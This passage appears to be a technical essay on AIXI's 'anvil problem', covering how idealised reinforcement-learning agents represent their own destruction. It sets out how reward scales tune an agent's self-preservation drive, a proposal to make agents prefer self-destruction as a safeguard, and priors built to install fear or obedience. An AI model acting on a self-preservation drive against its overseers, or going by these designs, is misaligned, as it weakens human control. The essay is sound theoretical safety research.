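where $s$ runs over all percept sequences from step $t$ to step $k$, $\mu^{\pi}(s \mid h)$ is the probability of $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $r_k$ is the last reward in $s$. The discount at step $k$ is $\gamma_k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discounts still to come. In the twin environment, the percept sequences under the inner sum fall into two groups. Sequences without the death percept have the same probability as in $\mu$, so they add the same amount. Sequences that contain it must also end in it, because it repeats for ever, so their last reward $r_k$ is 0 and they add nothing. The two sums are therefore equal for every policy, and a policy that is best in one environment is best in the other.

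This makes precise the anonymous specialist's remark about the endless black screen. If the screen's reward is 0, AIXI has no reason to distinguish it from an end to all percepts. Xia's death symbol is also unnecessary, since an endless row of 2s with a reward of 0 would have the same effect on AIXI's choices as an end to percepts, which its class of environments already allows.

The equivalence depends on how AIXI counts rewards. Leike and Hutter show that the original definition of value for an unlimited future counted only the rewards in futures that never end. In their example, one action brings a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other brings a tiny reward and the environment continues for ever with no further reward. The original definition gives the first action a value of 0, so the agent takes the tiny reward. The definition would cause a worse problem for a real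 robot if every plan carried at least a one-in-a-million risk of destruction at each step. The probability of surviving for ever would then be zero, so every plan would have a value of exactly 0 and the robot would have no reason to prefer one to another.

Leike and Hutter recommend a definition that also counts the reward an agent receives before its environment ends, and Martin and colleagues use it. Leike and Hutter recommended it to make AIXI easier to approximate. They called the question of whether environments can really end "a philosophical debate we do not want to engage in here".

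### Where zero lies on the reward scale

Silence always has a value of 0, even when the builders change all the other rewards. Suppose a robot knows its environment, including that dropping the anvil brings certain death. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the robot gets 0.5 a step for staying intact, staying intact is worth 50 and dropping the anvil is worth 0, so the robot stays intact.

Now the builders subtract 1 from every reward, so the scale runs from −1 to 0. Staying intact brings −0.5 a step, which is worth −50. After the drop there are no percepts, so there are no rewards to subtract from. The drop is still worth 0, so the robot drops the anvil.

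Martin and colleagues proved both results in general. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that brings certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. In most of reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are best. Leike and Hutter note that this holds if the environment is a proper measure. For example, if the anvil led to an endless black screen at the lowest reward, the shift would lower the values of both staying and dropping by 100.

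A builder who uses pain signals should therefore be careful with negative rewards. A robot with a permanently damaged joint that earns −0.1 a step expects a total of −10, so it would choose certain death over continuing. To avoid this, the builder can keep every reward positive and signal pain with a smaller one.

Builders can also raise the whole reward range. Martin and colleagues write that the range works as a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself. Suppose rewards run from $c$ to $c+1$ and the robot receives $c+0.5$ a step. Over 100 steps, it loses $100c+50$ by dying and gains only 50 by rising to the maximum reward. It drops the anvil only if it gives improvement more than $2c+1$ times the weight of death. With $c=512$ the factor is 1,025, enough to make up for ten extra bits. The same robot would refuse any job with more than about a one in a thousand risk of destruction,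 even for the maximum reward. Raising the range works only through programs that stop producing output. If the robot instead expects a black screen at the lowest reward, that reward rises with all the others.

Martin and colleagues suggest using the negative scale as a safeguard. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became a threat to people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

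The two theorems cover an agent that already knows the risk, but AIXI has only an estimate, which changes as it survives. When rewards range from 0 to 1, any probability that AIXI assigns to silence lowers the value of dropping the anvil. The theorems don't establish how large that probability will be before the first drop.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read AIXI's missing probability as ignorance about what comes next as it is to read it as the chance of death. Similarly, if a weather forecaster gave rain a probability of 50 per cent and sunshine 30 per cent, nobody would take the remaining 20 per cent as the chance of no weather tomorrow.

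Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to danger, and a program that models the robot's death can keep producing blank output forever. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post announcing the paper, Wyeth writes that he does not think the interpretation of the loss as a chance of death "has been sufficiently justified". Hutter also helped write the paper that proposed this interpretation.

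On the ignorance reading, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Each distribution divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. In the forecaster's case, the chance of rain could be anything from 50 to 70 per cent. Because the agent has many distributions instead of one, it needs a rule for choosing a policy. Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious rule, based on the Choquet integral, that judges each policy by the distribution under which it does worst.

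If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the cautious rule then gives each policy the same value as the death reading does. On other reward scales, the two readings differ. In this table, the robot again earns the middle reward at every step, and no program predicts any percept after the drop.

| Reward scale | Staying intact | Drop, read as death | Drop, read as ignorance with the worst case assumed |
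|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −50 | 0 | −100 |
| 1 to 2 | 150 | 0 | 100 |

On the negative scale, the cautious agent leaves the anvil alone. It assumes the worst possible continuation if its percepts end, so it gains nothing by ending them, however low its rewards. The suicidal behaviour that Martin and colleagues found therefore depends on the death reading. But on the scale from 1 to 2, the cautious agent has less to fear from the anvil, because the worst continuation it considers is a reward of 1 for ever.

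An example from the paper shows how much this can matter. At every step the agent chooses action 1, which brings a reward of 1, or action 2, which brings a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each reward counts for half as much as the one before, starting at one half. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Read as death, always choosing action 2 is worth

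$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3},$$

so the agent plays safe. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the cautious rule gives action 2 a higher value than this, because 0 is not among the possible rewards. With a reward of 1 at every step after the ending, the value comes to $1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$. The agent that assumes the worst now takes an even chance of ending the interaction at every step.

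The cautious rule is technically more convenient because a program can often approximate the rule's values from below, getting steadily closer, even for goals other than reward. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative. But convenience is not evidence about what happens to a robot when it is destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter also say that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They mention Solomonoff's normalization as another approach. Roughly, this ignores the programs that make no prediction and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to one.

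Normalization could be dangerous in the anvil case. Suppose the robot assigns half of its weight to programs that stop producing output after the drop, 40 per cent to programs in which nothing changes, and 10 per cent to programs in which its reward rises to the maximum. With rewards from 0 to 1, the drop is worth $0.5 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 100 = 30$ under either the death reading or the cautious rule, less than the 50 for staying intact. If the designers normalize, this removes the programs that stop and doubles the other weights. The drop is then worth $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 100 = 60$, so the robot lets go of the anvil.

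## Changing the prior: built-in caution and hypotheses that include the agent

Normalization changes AIXI's prior, and in this example it makes the robot less careful. Designers can also change the prior to make the robot more careful, either by writing the danger in by hand or by adding hypotheses that include the agent, in the hope that it will work out the danger on its own.

### Deleting hypotheses

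In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia suggests that a finite horizon might substitute for a concept of death. An AIXI that counts rewards only up to step 1,000,000 ignores everything after that, which she thinks is equivalent to being dead. Bensinger answers that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, while an anvil can fall at any time before it.

Xia then proposes editing the hypothesis class. The designers list the percepts that reliably signal death, such as an anvil filling the camera's view. They delete every hypothesis in which the reward stays above the minimum after such a percept, and scale up the weights of the rest. Suppose AIXI gave 70 per cent of its weight to life going on as before, 29 per cent to an improvement and 1 per cent to zero reward for ever. Deleting the first two groups raises the weight on zero reward for ever from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The designers don't need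 to know how much weight the universal prior gives to death, as long as it gives some.

Bensinger objects that nobody could write the list, because the designers would have to work out in advance every sequence of pixels that a webcam might record just before the robot is destroyed. A rule that cuts off all high rewards after a certain time step is easy to formalize, but it doesn't help.

A wrong entry on the list could do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the anvil fills the camera's view, lands slightly to the left, and the next reward is 0.5 as usual. The designers have deleted every hypothesis that allowed this, so all the remaining ones assign it a probability of zero. Updating the weights then requires dividing by zero, which leaves AIXI with no beliefs to act on. If the designers instead shrank the unwanted weights by a factor of a million, a near miss would only return the robot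 to roughly the prior it had before the change.

Armok_GoB, a commenter on Bensinger's essay, proposed an approach that needs no list. AIXI would learn that it affects the world only through a tiny voltage, and that whenever the voltage fails, time skips forward to when it returns. Its prior would also include a chance that the universe ends, which would grow with time in the universe, including the time AIXI skips. The robot would lose nothing from a night without power, but it might be millions of years before somebody restored a crushed processor's voltage, and the universe would probably end first. This cleverly uses the clock jumps that otherwise make a loss of power look harmless, but it depends on AIXI believing that nobody will repair the robot.

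### A bad life before this one

Xia also considers tricking AIXI. The engineers would start it in a simulated hell and then move it into its body. AIXI might conclude that being without a body means misery, and that it will return to that misery if the anvil crushes its body.

Bensinger expects the false belief to distort AIXI's other beliefs. AIXI would look for the shortest program that produces both the hell and the laboratory, and that program might differ from ordinary physics in ways its builders had not foreseen. Xia replies that AIXI would test any odd predictions and find them false. Bensinger answers that it should then also discover that people put it in a hell chamber for a while, and that this has nothing to do with anvils. If AIXI avoids testing the belief about hell because the risk seems too great, it may avoid other things for the same reason.

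The engineers could avoid some of this by telling the truth. Before connecting any sensors or motors, they could run the processor for a thousand steps on blank percepts and zero reward. AIXI might later read the laboratory's records of this and confirm that it had no body at the time. This would teach the same lesson as the unplugging experiment, but from the start of the robot's life. It would also have the same weakness, because the processor would be running throughout.

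### Where priors come from

Bensinger thinks that building fears into an agent by hand doesn't address the underlying problem. A newborn baby that has never seen anything dangerous and a Cartesian agent might both drop an anvil on themselves, but the baby would do it out of ignorance and the agent because of a bias in its prior. AIXI is supposed to make mistakes only when its data are inadequate. Bensinger says engineers can never fully eliminate ignorance but might be able to eliminate bias. By that standard, giving the agent a false fear of hell would add a second bias that hides the original one.

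V_V replies that people come to understand fatal dangers through a combination of innate priors and tutoring, and thinks something similar could work for AIXI. Bensinger himself writes that young and unreflective people rely on adults or evolved innate intelligence to survive. Evolution could supply such priors because it acts on populations. An animal that walks off a cliff learns nothing, but the next generation descends from the animals that stayed back. A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designers have to supply these priors.

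Cyan, the statistician, had no objection to loading an AI with true information about the world. The designers could feed AIXI a library of textbooks and accident reports as its first percepts, and use the resulting weights as its prior. Programs without any physics would lose most of their weight before the robot took its first step. That would shorten the early period in which the robot seems to be in most danger. But if two programs make the same predictions about the library and differ only about what this robot will perceive after its destruction, their relative weights will still be those of the original prior.

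### A machine that favours caution

The original weights depend on which universal machine (in effect, which programming language) the designers choose, and they can choose one on which the program for "anvils are fatal" is short. To build it, they modify any universal machine so that if a program starts with 0, the new machine simulates a particular world in which anvils destroy robots. If the program starts with 1, the new machine runs the rest of it as the old one would. The chosen world now takes one bit to specify and gets half the weight, and every other program is one bit longer. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

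The choice of universal machine hardly matters for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence of bits only by a constant. They show that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent's beliefs affect its actions, and so the evidence it gets, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it believes.

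Their most striking example is the dogmatic prior. Take any policy $\pi$ that a program can carry out, any universal mixture $\xi$, and any number $\varepsilon$ above zero. Leike and Hutter proved that there is another universal mixture, $\xi'$, with the following property. For every history $h$ in which the agent has so far followed $\pi$, if

$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}(h) > \varepsilon,$$

then the action $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal one for an AIXI that uses $\xi'$. In words, AIXI obeys $\pi$ for as long as the original mixture expects obedience to be worth more than $\varepsilon$.

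To prove this, they construct an environment $\nu$ that gives the same percepts as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to hell, meaning a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no percept changes their relative weights. Scaled to add up to one, the weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

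Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the policy is to carry boxes carefully and never go near an anvil. Values here are on the same scale as rewards, so a robot that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

| | If $\xi$ is right (weight 9%) | If $\nu$ is right (weight 91%) | Value to AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the routine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Depart from it, with the best possible result | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

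The robot follows the routine and would depart from it only if carrying boxes came to look nearly worthless. After a million steps the weights are still 91 and 9 per cent, because the robot has never departed from the routine, which is the only way to test them.

So designers can install caution that lasts. This version is of little use, though, because they would have to write the robot's entire behaviour themselves, and AIXI would only imitate it. The same construction can work with a list of forbidden acts, where $\nu$ sends the robot to hell only if it does something on the list. A forbidden act is then worth at most 0.09, so the robot avoids it whenever some permitted plan is worth more. Until the robot breaks a rule, $\nu$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$, so this caution doesn't distort the robot's model of physics as the before-life might. But a program has to be able to recognize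 every act on the list, and, as in Bensinger's first objection, somebody has to think of the dangers.

An accident can still disprove $\nu$. Suppose the robot's arm slips, it does something forbidden, and its next reward is 0.5. $\nu$ gave this outcome zero probability, so its weight falls from 91 per cent to zero, and the robot also loses its caution about everything else on the list. The designers could write a separate hypothesis for each danger. But if ten such hypotheses share the 91 per cent equally, each has only about 9 per cent, and a forbidden act could be worth as much as 0.91.

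### The same method with a bad policy

The theorem holds even if the policy is not sensible. Suppose the policy is to stand in a corner forever, and the ordinary hypotheses give this a value of 0.2. A robot with this prior stays in the corner and never discovers that it could earn 0.9 by working.

A policy can also have the robot wait until step 1,000 and then drop an anvil on itself. If the ordinary hypotheses mostly predict that the robot will carry on as usual afterwards, the value of this policy just before the drop is well above 0.1. The robot then drops the anvil because it expects a worse outcome if it doesn't.

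Leike and Hutter show that the condition on the policy's value offers little protection, since a designer can make $\varepsilon$ small enough to cover any chosen number of steps. For every computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy would earn, in every environment. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, some universal prior can make any policy at all the only optimal one.

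In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, a machine tosses a coin for each action during the robot's lifetime and swaps "lift" and "leave" whenever the coin lands heads. Averaged over all possible tosses, both actions lead to the same expected reward, so AIXI is indifferent between them. Whether it drops the anvil then depends on how its designers told it to break ties. They call this machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than the number of steps in the robot's life.

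A criterion for which machines are natural would help, but Leike and Hutter write that none is in sight. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. Both sides of the anvil dispute therefore need to specify the machine before they can settle whether the universal prior makes AIXI drop the anvil.

They also mention that making AIXI explore more than it would by itself could remedy bad priors. A robot that explored more would soon find out that leaving the corner is safe, but it would also be more likely to drop the anvil on itself.

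### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger wants to replace AIXI rather than add fears to it. His agent's hypotheses would have two parts, a physical universe and a bridge hypothesis that specifies which physical states in that universe are the agent's experiences. AIXI has a single bridge that it can never revise, since it identifies its experiences with whatever a program outputs. It can't consider whether its sensation of a 3 is the same thing as a certain pattern of bits in a simulated chip. Bensinger's agent could, and it would look for the simplest lawful universe in which data like its own are likely to occur.

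Such an agent might believe that its experiences are states of a particular chip. If its physics implies that an anvil crushes the chip, then after the impact there are no chip states left for the bridge to map to experiences. This is close to Cyan's combination of physics with a rule for reading the percepts, which AIXI can already consider. Bensinger sees a difference because he thinks AIXI can consider every way the world might be, but not every way it might itself be located in the world.

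Another commenter, laofmoonster, suspected that bridges only move the problem back a step, because nothing in them marks one end as a self in a way that would change behaviour. Bensinger concedes that the proposal is informal and that nobody has shown mathematically that it would give better results. It may well be the right way to think about a physical agent, but it does not yet specify an agent that anyone could prove results about.

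V_V thought that AIXI's hypothesis class already contained something similar. Some of its programs simulate a world that includes a subroutine called AGENT. Such a program takes AIXI's next action as input, then ignores AIXI's later actions and uses AGENT's choices instead. If the next action drops an anvil on AGENT, the simulated world has no agent left to earn rewards, so AIXI could learn from the program that dropping the anvil is a bad idea. AGENT can only approximate AIXI, but V_V wasn't sure that this was a severe problem. He saw a separate difficulty in how AIXI would come to give such programs a high weight in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

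### Reflective oracles

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses a reflective oracle to get around the rule that AIXI cannot appear in its own hypothesis class.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle. For example, a machine can ask it whether another machine will output 1 with probability greater than one half.

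MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* explains that the oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions randomly. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle would be wrong if it always said yes, because the machine would always output 0, and wrong if it always said no, because the machine would always output 1. If the oracle tosses a fair coin instead, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is false.

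An AIXI with access to such an oracle can consider environments that also consult the oracle, including those that contain other agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over that class. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on their answers but can't determine how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They add that it still needs unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

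The main theorems show that players of this kind in a game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. A robot running reflective AIXI could have a hypothesis that exactly describes a second robot. But each hypothesis still treats the first robot's own actions as input from outside, as in ordinary AIXI, and the theorems don't imply that the robot would avoid dropping an anvil on itself.

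One feature of the construction may even make matters worse. Wyeth and colleagues work with environments whose percept probabilities always sum to one, so a program that stops producing output no longer counts as an ending. The oracle supplies percepts instead, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not require them to have zero reward. The agent can still represent death as an endless blank with no reward, but it can no longer use the simpler kind of ending, in which the program just stops producing output.

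The other is that when the players don't know the game, the proof covers players that use Thompson sampling. Such a player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as though it were true before picking again. If a robot's weight on the hypothesis that the anvil will set it free stays at 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will act on that hypothesis at least once in a hundred picks.

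### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues dropped AIXI's assumption that it will always choose the best action later. Their agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a mixture $\zeta$ of possible policies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that it updates this mixture according to how well each policy predicted the agent's actions, and uses it in place of an exhaustive search through future plans. In the notation of Wyeth and colleagues, it chooses

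$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_{a} V_{\xi}^{\zeta}(ha).$$

That is, it picks the next action that looks best if it afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

Learning how it tends to act could help the robot at the nuclear disaster site. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.9 per step in a radioactive room when it works properly, 0.1 when radiation makes it misbehave, and 0.5 outside. On earlier visits it misbehaved nine times out of ten. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.9 and goes in. Self-AIXI has learned how it tends to act in the room, so it expects roughly 0.18 and stays out.

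A crushed processor leaves no such record. Wyeth and colleagues also require the policies in the mixture to assign all their probability to actions, so Self-AIXI always expects to act next. Like AIXI, it can only predict the anvil's danger through its hypotheses about the environment.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. One was that nobody had constructed a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI itself, and they filled this gap using reflective oracles. They left another condition, on how the agent behaves off-policy, unproved. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Self-AIXI fails to converge to AIXI. This makes little difference to the anvil problem, since an agent that did converge to AIXI would treat anvils the way AIXI does.

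### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put the agent inside its hypotheses is to let each program predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent with such hypotheses joint AIXI. A program gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, and the action the agent is considering also counts as evidence.

That last feature could be dangerous. Suppose joint AIXI picks up its first anvil and gives equal weight to two universes. In the sturdy universe, robots like it drop their first anvil 10 per cent of the time and earn 0.9 a step afterwards. In the fragile one, they drop it 0.1 per cent of the time and earn nothing afterwards. Not dropping the anvil is worth 0.5 in both. Ordinary AIXI would value the drop at 0.45 and so wouldn't drop it. Joint AIXI reasons that if it drops the anvil, it is probably in the sturdy universe, where drops are more common.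 This raises the weight of that universe to 99 per cent and the value of the drop to 0.89, so it drops the anvil. The same reasoning could equally make it more cautious, if robots were more inclined to drop anvils in universes where doing so kills them. But a program that contains a sensible robot will predict drops mainly where they are harmless.

Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that an adversary can pick a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's mixture never settles on this rule. Ordinary AIXI's mixture would learn the rule, because it doesn't have to predict the actions. The adversary's sequence is uncomputable, and they note that joint AIXI may never produce it when choosing its own actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well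 in reasonable environments.

Solomonoff's normalization fixes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalized mixture learns any deterministic environment in the usual class, even when an adversary picks the actions. They think the result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The two results together show that the original mixture fails because it keeps leaving some probability unassigned. If it had kept giving much probability to the wrong reward, scaling up the assigned probabilities would not have fixed it. On the reading of Martin and colleagues, this means that joint AIXI repeatedly gives some probability to receiving no further percept, however often it survives. Normalization removes that probability, but it also removes the silent hypotheses that had kept the robot from letting go of the anvil, so restoring joint AIXI's ability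 to learn may make it less cautious.

### A universe with the agent in it

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the same idea much further. Its agents hold beliefs about universes that include both the agent and its surroundings. Reflective oracles, or a new device called the reflective universal inductor, let the agents give the true universe some weight even when it contains other agents of the same kind. Like joint AIXI, these agents treat their own choices as evidence. Two copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma can each expect the other to make the same choice, and so cooperate.

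This framework can represent death in a way that AIXI cannot. A history alternates between actions and percepts, and the probability of continuing it for one more step is

$$\pi(a \mid h)\;\nu(e \mid h a).$$

Martin and colleagues represented death in the second factor, as the chance that no percept arrives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the action probabilities in the first factor can also add up to less than one. The missing probability can represent the chance that the agent takes no action because it no longer exists. Suppose that after the anvil lands, a universe assigns a total probability of only 0.05 to the robot taking any action. The robot can then expect almost no further reward in that universe, even if the laboratory remains pleasant. This represents the destruction of the robot's processor much better than a black screen does.

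The class contains all computable universes, including ones in which the robot stops acting when the anvil lands. The convergence theorems concern predictions along the history that actually happens, so they don't determine how much weight these universes have before the first drop. The weights also still depend on a choice of machine, so designers could install a dogma here too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists what a theory of embedded intelligence should achieve, but expressly leaves out cases where the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy, which is what an anvil does.

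In Orseau and Ring's most radical model, from 2012, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world, so the world can overwrite it like anything else on the tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that doesn't model its environment. It keeps a mixture of programs that predict the return, meaning the total reward that will follow an action, and learns by comparing those predictions with the returns it receives. It doesn't need to understand what an anvil is, as long as it predicts a low return from dropping one. But if the anvil crushes the robot, the agent can't record that return or learn from it.

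## Why a fatal mistake teaches nothing

A robot can save time by taking a shortcut under an old crane, but on one trip in ten the crane drops a brick on whatever is below. If the brick only breaks a wheel, that one accident refutes every hypothesis on which the shortcut is safe. Of a thousand robots that each make fifty trips, about 995 will have lost a wheel and learned that the shortcut is dangerous. If the brick crushes the robot instead, those 995 are destroyed, and the five still running have never seen a brick fall.

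A robot can learn from pain, a burned-out motor or a magnet because it receives a percept afterwards, but a fatal mistake leaves it with no further percepts to update on. Critics can raise this objection against every plan to teach AIXI caution through experience.

### What survival teaches

Martin and colleagues proved that surviving a risk can only shift AIXI's beliefs toward its environment being safe. They call an environment safe if it always returns a percept, and risky if the probabilities of its percepts sometimes sum to less than one. They interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. Solomonoff's normalization turns a risky environment $\mu$ into a safe one, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, by removing the chance of death and keeping the relative probabilities of the percepts. They assume that the hypothesis class contains both environments, which is a mild assumption for a class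 as large as AIXI's.

Suppose the robot survives a step on which $\mu$ gave death a probability of $L$. If $w$ stands for the weight AIXI gives to a hypothesis, then

$$\frac{w_{\mu}(\text{after})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(\text{after})} = (1-L)\,\frac{w_{\mu}(\text{before})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(\text{before})}.$$

The percept the robot received was possible in both environments, but it was more probable in the safe twin, where death has no share of the probability. The factor $1-L$ is never above one, so the odds of "risky" against "safe" never rise. Only the robot's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the robot can't observe that.

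$L$ is 0.1 for each trip under the crane. If AIXI starts with equal weights on the crane being risky and being safe, surviving fifty trips multiplies the odds that it is risky by $0.9^{50}$, which is about 0.005.

| Trips survived | Weight of "risky" | AIXI's estimate of dying on the next trip | True risk | Robots still running, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% | 349 |
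| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 10% | 122 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% | 5 |

These beliefs affect what the robot does. Suppose the long way round earns it 0.5 a step and the shortcut earns it 1, with the usual discount of one per cent. Always taking the shortcut is worth 100 if the crane is safe and only about 8 if it is risky. With equal weight on each possibility, AIXI values the shortcut at 54 and the long way at 50, so it takes the shortcut. An agent that knew the crane was risky would compare 8 with 50 and take the long way. Each trip that AIXI survives raises its value for the shortcut, to more than 99 after fifty trips. Martin and colleagues make the general point that the more risk AIXI survives, the further its behaviour departs from that of an agent that knows the danger.

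AIXI is right to count its own survival as evidence that the crane is safe, even though it could not have observed anything else. Suppose a thousand robots work under safe cranes and another thousand under risky ones. After fifty trips 1,005 robots are left, and 1,000 of them work under safe cranes. A survivor should therefore be 99.5 per cent sure that its crane is safe. If it ignored its survival and stayed at 50 per cent, it would be much too pessimistic.

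So the survivors' beliefs are fine on average. The 995 crushed robots had also updated correctly after every trip they survived, but this did not protect them. Only a higher starting weight on "risky" could have kept them from going under the crane. If that weight had been 55 per cent instead of 50, the average value of the shortcut would have been slightly below 50, and none of them would have taken it.

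### What "with probability 1" means for an agent that can die

Martin and colleagues also proved that, in any computable risky environment and for any endless sequence of actions, with probability 1 AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die at the next step goes to zero over time. They add that this happens whatever the true chance of death is.

The phrase "with probability 1" needs care, because it can make AIXI's delusion sound inevitable. If the robot walks under the crane every day forever, its chance of surviving $n$ trips is $0.9^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so its chance of surviving forever is zero. A claim about what almost every robot that survives forever comes to believe is then true only because there are no such robots, and any other claim about them would be equally true.

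The claim is substantive when the robot has a chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent on the first trip, 1 per cent on the second, 0.1 per cent on the third, and so on. The robot then has an 89 per cent chance of surviving for ever, but its true risk also shrinks to zero, so AIXI's estimate is right in the long run. In general, a robot can have a chance of surviving for ever only if the risks along its path add up to a finite total, which requires them to shrink to zero. The probability that a robot survives for ever and stays wrong about a lasting danger is therefore zero.

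The proof contains something more useful than the statement of the theorem. It compares AIXI's predictions with those of the safe twin, and shows that the squared differences between them, added up over the whole of time, have an expected total of at most

$$\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}}),$$

where $K$ is again the length in bits of the shortest description. This holds even when the twin itself supplies the percepts, and the twin never kills the robot, so the trouble with probability zero doesn't arise. As long as a robot in the risky world is alive, its history looks like one the twin could have produced.

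The bound limits how often AIXI can give death a high probability and then survive. Suppose the twin takes 1,000 bits to describe and is deterministic. Each time AIXI gives death a probability of one half and survives, it uses up at least 0.25 of a total of 693, so it can expect to do this at most about 2,800 times, however long it lives. AIXI can still give death a high probability at particular moments, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely if it keeps surviving.

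### The cliff it never jumps from

Everything so far concerns risks that the robot takes and survives. Martin and colleagues also describe an environment with two actions. One is always safe. The other is a jump off a cliff, which kills the robot for certain. An AIXI that starts with enough weight on the jump being fatal never jumps, and nothing it sees on the safe path tells it anything about the jump. A world where the jump is fatal and a world where it is harmless both predict the same percepts for a robot that stays on the path, so their relative weights never move. (Normalization can't produce the harmless world in this case, since after a certain death there is no probability left to scale up. Some other program has to supply it.)

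In Martin and colleagues' summary, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". It becomes certain that what it does won't kill it, but still believes that doing something else would. Leike and Hutter state the general rule that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

The cliff example partly supports AIXI's defenders, because a robot that starts with enough caution about a certain death stays cautious, as it did with the dogmatic prior. But a robot that starts with too little caution will jump, and nothing it experiences on the path will warn it first.

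However, surviving smaller risks can make an agent less cautious about fatal ones. Suppose a mountain-rescue robot considers two hypotheses. One is that heights are deadly, with a one per cent chance of a fatal slip on every walk along the edge and certain death from a jump. The other is that the robot never slips and would land softly if it jumped. After it survives 300 walks along the edge, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second fall about twentyfold, and the robot loses some of its fear of jumping. It would keep that fear if it gave enough weight to a third hypothesis, that its footing is firm but the drop is fatal. A robot that has learned ordinary physics probably has such a hypothesis, but one that has learned only a rule of thumb about heights may not.

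### Agents that try everything

Leike and Hutter mentioned extra exploration as a possible remedy for the mistakes that a bad prior causes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what happens to an agent that explores enough to correct any such mistake.

The standard they consider is asymptotic optimality. An agent with policy $\pi$ meets the strong version if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

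$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^{*}$ is the value of the best possible policy from that point on. The weak version only requires the gap to vanish on average over time. Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so a crushed robot passes. It earns nothing, but no policy could earn anything from that position. A stricter standard, low regret, requires an agent to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning. Agents designed for low regret in worlds where mistakes are recoverable were already well known to fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues show that even the more lenient standard is dangerous.

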